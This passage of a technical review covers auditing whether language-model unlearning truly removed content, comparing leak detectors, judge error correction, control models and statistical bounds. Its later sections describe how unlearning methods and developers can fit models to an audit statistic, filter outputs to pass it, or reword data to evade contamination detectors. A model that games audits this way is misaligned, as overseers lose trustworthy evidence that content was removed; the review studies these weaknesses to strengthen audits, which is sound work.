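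*Scrub It Out!* (2025) deals with sensitive information in code and tries to preserve the code around it. Rewriting matters less if the information is a password, because a reworded password no longer works.

In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, testing their method against fourteen others on two models and two code collections. UNBIND leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts its hidden states during generation whenever they resemble those produced by the removed code. It lowered BLEU on 300 removed Python examples by 97.3% to 99.1%, while the model solved nearly as many programming problems as before. The researchers also tried six kinds of prompt, with five answers to each. Depending on the model and collection, between 188 and 262 of the 300 examples produced an exact match of at least 50 tokens before the intervention, and at most two did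 afterwards.

The evaluation varied the prompts but still compared outputs literally with the removed code. The renamed version of `total` shares at most five consecutive tokens with the original, so a model could return a renamed copy of every removed example and still pass a 50-token test. BLEU also fell well below the level of a model trained without the removed code. With Qwen2.5-Coder on one collection, it was 0.004 after UNBIND and 0.09 for the retrained model. UNBIND evidently steers the model further from the original text than leaving that text out of training would.

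Shan and colleagues used code embeddings to find programs related to the removed ones, and unit tests to measure general programming skill. They did not use these tools to check whether the model's answers still did the same thing as the removed code, although the tools could have helped. Neither their study nor the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues uses clone detection to measure forgetting.

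## Building an audit that is hard to pass by rewording

Every detector covered so far misses some kinds of rewording, but they don't all miss the same kinds, so an auditor can catch more by combining them. The order mainly affects how much work the audit takes. The auditor can run the easier steps on every answer first, leaving only a few answers for the steps that take more work.

Suppose the pump manual from the earlier example states 300 separate facts, and the developer says unlearning has removed them all. The numbers in this example are invented.

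### From questions to human review

The auditor first writes ten versions of the question about each fact, in several wordings and languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance on which changes to make. It measures how probable the correct answer remains after unlearning, across 25 types of paraphrase and 174 combinations of language and script. Paraphrases that used modal verbs, such as "can" or "should", left the answers most accessible in all three model families. Script also mattered: after unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, the probability of one correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in Hindi script.

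Next, the auditor samples three answers to each version, because some leaks appear only occasionally. That makes 30 answers per fact and 9,000 in all.

A language-identification program then labels each answer. This step removes no answers, but it shows which ones a word matcher can't handle. The auditor should also count gibberish separately, as Skow and colleagues do.

A lightweight filter removes answers that are clearly unrelated to the manual. It might use multilingual embeddings with a low similarity threshold, because a false alarm at this stage only adds one more answer to read, while a miss lets a leak go undetected.

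A judge model reads the remaining answers and removes most of those that resemble the manual without revealing anything. The judge prompt in *Decouple to Forget* suits this job because it counts a paraphrase or a partial disclosure as a leak, but not a refusal or a clearly different fact. The judge in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) assigns six labels, including one for naming the target, even in misspelt or translated form, and another for revealing information specific to the target. Separate labels are useful because an answer can give someone's address without naming the person.

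Finally, people read every answer the judge flagged and a sample of the others. Reading the flagged answers removes the remaining false alarms. The table is based on the assumptions that 180 of the 9,000 answers leak, that the filter passes on 90% of leaks and 10% of other answers, and that the judge has 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity on the answers it receives.

| Point in the audit | Leaks still in the audit | Innocent answers still in the audit |
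|---|---|---|
| After sampling | 180 | 8,820 |
| After the filter | 162 | 882 |
| After the judge | 154 | 26 |
| After human review | 154 | 0 |

With the filter, the judge does almost 8,000 fewer readings, but the filter misses 18 leaks. Later stages can only confirm or discard what they receive, so a better judge can't recover those 18. The combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, and even a perfect judge would raise it only to 90%.

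Reading a random sample of the discarded answers is a weak check on the filter. The 18 lost leaks are among 7,956 discarded answers, so a sample of 300 has only about an even chance of containing any. A more efficient check is to plant known reproductions among the answers, including paraphrases and translations, and count how many get through the filter. If the audit is small and each answer has one known reference, the auditor can skip the filter and send everything to the judge. The filter becomes necessary when there are hundreds of thousands of answers, or when an answer might match any passage in a large collection.

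Answers on which detectors disagree are good candidates for the human sample. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compares a judge's leakage scores with ROUGE-L on 1,280 answers from unlearned models. The two scores had a correlation of 0.92, but for 27 answers the judge's score was high and ROUGE-L was low. One person could read those 27 answers in half an hour. The study's own human check covered only ten answers, which is too few to measure an error rate. Even if a judge were right about all ten, its true error rate could be as high as 26%.

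### How false alarms add up

Drawing more answers gives the detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent answers and the audit counts a fact as remembered if any of its 30 answers gets a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

A model never trained on the manual would then appear to retain about 78 of the manual's 300 facts. Reducing the 26% to 5% would require the detector's false-alarm rate to be about 0.17% per answer.

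The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one answer to a question may wrongly flag the next. If all 30 verdicts were always right or wrong together, the chance of a wrong flag would stay at 1%, so the real figure is between 1% and 26%.

This similarity between answers also means that 9,000 answers provide less information than they seem to. Epidemiologists have the same problem with animals from one herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

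$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

Here *b* is the number of observations per group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With 30 answers per fact and a correlation of 0.2, *D* is 6.8, so 9,000 answers estimate the overall share of leaking answers about as precisely as 1,300 independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is about 580 independent answers. Adding facts therefore usually improves the estimate more than adding samples per fact, although more samples still help find rare leaks.

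Having a person check each flagged answer removes most false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, a model that does not reproduce the text produces about 90 flagged answers, which one person can check in an hour or two. Veterinary surveillance works this way when a disease is rare or absent. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that researchers can usually treat specificity as perfect in that setting, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or show that it is false.

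### Correcting the measured rate

Without that follow-up, the auditor can still correct the total. Suppose a judge flags 5% of answers, and an earlier check put its sensitivity at 0.85 and its specificity at 0.97 (all three numbers are invented). If *θ* is the true share of leaks, then

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

and solving for *θ* gives

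$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.05 + 0.97 - 1}{0.85 + 0.97 - 1} \approx 0.024$$

The true rate is about 2.4%, less than half the observed rate. Among 1,000 answers, about 24 would be leaks. The judge would flag 21 of them, along with 29 answers that contained no leak.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, and they include the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. If *p* is the observed rate among *n* answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ labelled leaks, and $q_0$ the specificity measured on $m_0$ labelled innocent answers, the variance is approximately

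$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 audited answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0 to about 6%. When leaks are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity term, so extra labels should go mainly to innocent answers. Labelling 1,000 innocent answers instead of 100 narrows the interval to between 0.4% and 4.7%.

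The correction depends on the judge's error rates, which may change from one model to another. Rates measured on one model also apply to another if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail badly. Fiedler had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology exam questions and calculated sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies small errors about elevenfold. Using one model's error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

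An auditor who measures the judge's errors on answers from a model that hasn't been unlearned takes the same risk, because unlearned models often write garbled or evasive text. In the 5% example, the corrected rate would be zero if the judge's true specificity were 0.95 and 4.8% if it were 0.99. Human annotators should therefore label answers from the unlearned model under test.

### When the audit finds nothing

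Suppose the audit asks about 300 facts and people confirm no leaks. If the audit detects each surviving fact with probability *s*, a share *π* of surviving facts would escape detection altogether with probability $(1 - \pi s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on what could remain:

$$\pi_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n \times s}$$

With *n* = 300 and a hypothetical sensitivity *s* of 0.5, the bound is 2%. Here *s* covers the whole audit, including the chance that the questions draw the fact out. If the questions draw out 60% of surviving facts and the later stages catch 86% of those, *s* is about 0.5.

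Public-health surveys use the same reasoning. According to *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for England's coronavirus testing study, 317 negative tests in an area, at 65% sensitivity, would rule out only a prevalence above 1.7%. The approximation above gives 1.5%.

If a detector's sensitivity is zero, finding no leaks puts no bound on the leak rate. An audit that looks only for the original English wording has practically no chance of recognising a Chinese answer, so finding nothing, even in three million questions, is not evidence that the model doesn't leak in Chinese. An average sensitivity can hide this, because a detector that catches every paraphrase and no translations would average 50% on an even mixture. The auditor should calculate a separate bound for each form of reproduction.

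Demanding no flags at all is unreasonable if nobody checks for false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm infection, has a formula for how many positive tests, *U*, to allow:

$$U + z\sqrt{U} = N\left[a + (b-a)\,t\right]$$

*N* is the number of tests, *a* is the false-alarm rate, *b* is the sensitivity, *t* is the highest acceptable leak rate, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 independent answers, a *t* of 1%, and the judge from the last example, the formula allows at most 29 flags. But the judge would raise about 30 false alarms on a model that leaks nothing, so a clean model would fail slightly more often than it passed. If the judge's specificity were 99.5%, the formula would allow at most 8 flags, and a clean model would pass about 93% of the time. An auditor should make this calculation before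 promising to certify a leak rate below 1%.

### Control models

Human reviewers can confirm that an answer contains a fact, but they can't tell whether the model learned it from the manual or guessed it. For example, "close the valve first" is a reasonable guess about many pumps. Auditors can measure how often such guesses succeed by testing a control model that was never trained on the manual, using the same questions, number of attempts and detectors.

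Skow and colleagues trained 103 models on their test facts and paired each with a control trained without the facts to be removed. They measure the access left after unlearning as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where *p* is the average probability of the correct answer in the unlearned model (*U*), the control (*O*) and the model before unlearning (*FT*). A score of 0 matches the control and 1 means that unlearning had no effect.

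| Method | Removed in the language of unlearning | Removed in other languages, average | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 82% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 64% | 75% |

GradDiff's 111% means it made the correct answers less probable than in the control. Without a control, this would look like excellent forgetting instead of overshooting. The average also hides the fact that a quarter of the access remained in the worst language. All of these figures are based on the probability of one reference answer, so they don't capture any probability that moved to a paraphrase.

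The same formula works for leak rates. Suppose worst-case scoring flags 30% of the manual's facts in the unlearned model, 26% in the control and 90% in the original model. The remaining access is (30 − 26)/(90 − 26), or about 6%, far below the raw leak rate of 30%.

Training a control often takes too much compute, and an older saved copy of the model may not exist. A partial substitute is to ask the unlearned model about invented facts in the same style, such as the settings of a pump that doesn't exist. Any "correct" answers must be guesses or detector errors. Dorna and colleagues made comparable unseen material for the TOFU benchmark by generating more fictitious authors with the original procedure. The invented facts must be as easy to guess as the real ones, or the baseline will be wrong.

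### What OpenUnlearning's tests show

Auditors can also use control models to test the metrics themselves. Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it separates their 30 models that learned the forget content from their 30 that didn't. They then test its robustness in two ways, using about 400 unlearned models. They exclude any model that lost more than 20% of its general usefulness or that the metric still classifies as retaining the content.

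The first test stores each parameter with only four bits of precision. This adds no knowledge, so if a metric suddenly finds more of the removed content, its earlier verdict was unreliable. The robustness score is the result before the change divided by the result after it, with a maximum of 1. (The paper's definition has "before" and "after" reversed, which would reward metrics whose results jump.)

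The second test retrains the unlearned model and a control on the forget set. If the unlearned model's score rises faster than the control's, the metric probably missed knowledge that remained after unlearning. This robustness score is the control's rise divided by the unlearned model's, again capped at 1.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to lower precision | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
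|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, the overall winner, measures how much of the reference answer *y* a model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly:

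$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : \text{the first } k \text{ tokens of } y \text{ make the model write the rest}\}$$

Surprisingly, a metric that requires exact wording ranked first, even though exact matching easily misses paraphrases. This may be because the faithfulness test uses models that either learned the content or didn't. None had been trained in a way that made the original answer unlikely but left its paraphrases likely. The robustness tests do use unlearned models, but they use the metric itself to check whether knowledge resurfaces, so a metric that never detects paraphrases could pass both kinds of test.

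These results come from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on TOFU. Dorna and colleagues tested no judge, entailment model or embedding detector, so an auditor can't use their ranking to decide whether extraction strength is better than a judge. Running those detectors on the same models would be useful, especially if the collection included models known to paraphrase what they were supposed to forget.

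### Tuning to the test

A developer can fit a model to an audit without intending to. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials for each unlearning method, which is ordinary practice. Suppose a developer makes 27 versions that all leak 5% of the time and tests each on 300 questions. If the results differ only by independent random error, the best version will appear to leak about 2.7% of the time. On a new set of questions, its measured rate would be around 5% again.

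Tuning can also select the wrong method. On OpenUnlearning's combined memorisation score, where higher means less knowledge, GradDiff gets 0.97 and a control that was not trained on the content gets 0.31. A developer who maximised that score would choose GradDiff, although SimNPO, at 0.32, is much closer to the control. Dorna and colleagues give GradDiff a very poor overall rating because its privacy score is almost zero.

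Some developers optimise the audit score directly and openly. In Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, the aim is to let a provider show a user that deletion took place. Their audit statistic compares the original model with the unlearned one on an answer's tokens *A*:

$$G = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

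A model passes if *G* clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. The first stage of the method trains the model until *G* reaches 6 on the forget set, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average, while keeping *G* near zero on the retain set. The audit score rose by more than 0.30 for three unlearning methods that had done badly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

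As Tiwary and colleagues say, the design guaranteed the rise. The first stage trains on the original answers, so nothing in it directly lowers the probability of a paraphrase. The second stage generates draft answers with the original model and discards those that *G* flags, so the deployed system still contains everything the user asked to have removed. That may be an acceptable way to control output, but a provider's own score on this statistic is weak evidence that the content has been deleted.

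Deliberate cheating is probably less common than carelessness. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) reviewed how developers keep exam questions out of training data and judged most of them negligent but honest. But they also found that determined rewriting cut a language-model detector's catch rate from over 97% to between 12% and 50%, depending on the exam. That detector searched training data, not the answers of unlearned models, so the figures may not apply to an audit.

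### Hidden questions, new judges and outside auditors

Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but this protects an unlearning audit only partially, because the developer has the forget set and can guess the subjects. If the forget set describes a particular pump, for example, the auditor can hide the wordings, the languages and the choice of judge, but the developer will still expect questions about that pump. The developer might respond by making the model refuse every question about pumps. Questions about other pumps, which belong in the retain set, would reveal this.

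Keeping the questions secret also becomes less effective over time. If the auditor sends them through the developer's own service, the developer can record them, and even a published score gives some feedback for the next round of tuning. Using new questions for every round solves this but makes results hard to compare over time, a problem that Dekoninck and colleagues raise about regularly renewed exams. Running the original model and the control on each new set helps, because *R* adjusts for a set that is easier.

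Changing the judge stops a developer from fitting a model to one judge's blind spots. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* uses GPT-5.4-nano to score answers during unlearning and GPT-5.6-luna to audit them afterwards. Both come from OpenAI, however, and related judges may share blind spots, so a judge from another company would be a stronger check. Each new judge also has its own error rates, so an auditor who changes judges without having people label a new sample can't tell whether a better score comes from a better model or a more lenient judge.

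An outside auditor has no reason to prefer a good score and can keep questions secret in a way the developer can't. But outsiders usually have less access. Tiwary and colleagues' statistic requires both the original model and the unlearned one, which normally only the provider has. Someone who can only send questions can still use the six-stage audit, but can't look for knowledge in the model's internal states or train it further to see what returns.

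An outside auditor also needs the removed content, which raises the same privacy problem as using an outside judge. If that content is a private address, the person who asked for the deletion could supply the reference answer, and the auditor could run the judge on a machine that keeps no records.

### Comparing the detectors

The ratings below apply to comparing one answer with one reference. U marks a rating based on answers from unlearned models, O marks one carried over from other fields, and J marks a judgement based on how the method works, without a direct test. All cost ratings are judgements.

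| Detector | Paraphrase | Translation | Code | False alarms | Cost | Resistance to tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or long-run matching | Fails (O) | Fails (U) | Fails on rewritten code (O) | Few if the run is long (O) | Very low | Very low (J) |
| ROUGE-L or BLEU | Poor (U) | Fails (U) | Poor (J) | Many (U) | Very low | Very low (U) |
| Soft word matching | Fair (O) | Untested | Untested | Some (O) | Low | Low (J) |
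| Embeddings | Good if the threshold fits (O) | Good if multilingual (O) | Fair (O) | Many on reversed meanings (O) | Low | Fair (J) |
| Entailment model | Good (U) | Untested between languages | Unsuitable (J) | Not measured separately | Medium | Fair (J) |
| Paraphrase classifier | Fair (O) | Untested between languages | Unsuitable (J) | Many (O) | Medium | Fair (J) |
| Judge model | Good on short answers (U) | Good in major languages (U) | Mixed (O) | Few on short answers (U) | High | Poor against determined rewriting (O) |
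| Small trained grader | Good (O) | Untested | Untested | Not measured separately | Low | Fair (J) |
| Token or tree clone matcher | Unsuitable (J) | Unsuitable (J) | Good for renamed copies only (J) | Some (J) | Low | Low (J) |
| Neural clone detector | Unsuitable (J) | Unsuitable (J) | Poor on new tasks (O) | Varies widely (O) | Medium | Fair (J) |
| Running the code | Unsuitable (J) | Unsuitable (J) | Good if the code runs (J) | Few for unusual tasks (J) | Medium | High (J) |

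Direct evidence supports the "very low" rating for ROUGE-L's resistance to tuning, because NPO sharply lowered the score on answers that still contained the fact. For most other detectors, nobody seems to have measured what happens when a developer trains against them. The code column contains no U because the code-unlearning studies didn't check whether their models' answers still did the same job as the removed programs.

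For the pump manual, the ratings support using embeddings with a low threshold first, then a judge and human readers. For a removed program, the auditor should instead start by running any code that will run, then use the judge for fragments that won't, because language models often fail to recognise a rewritten program as a clone.
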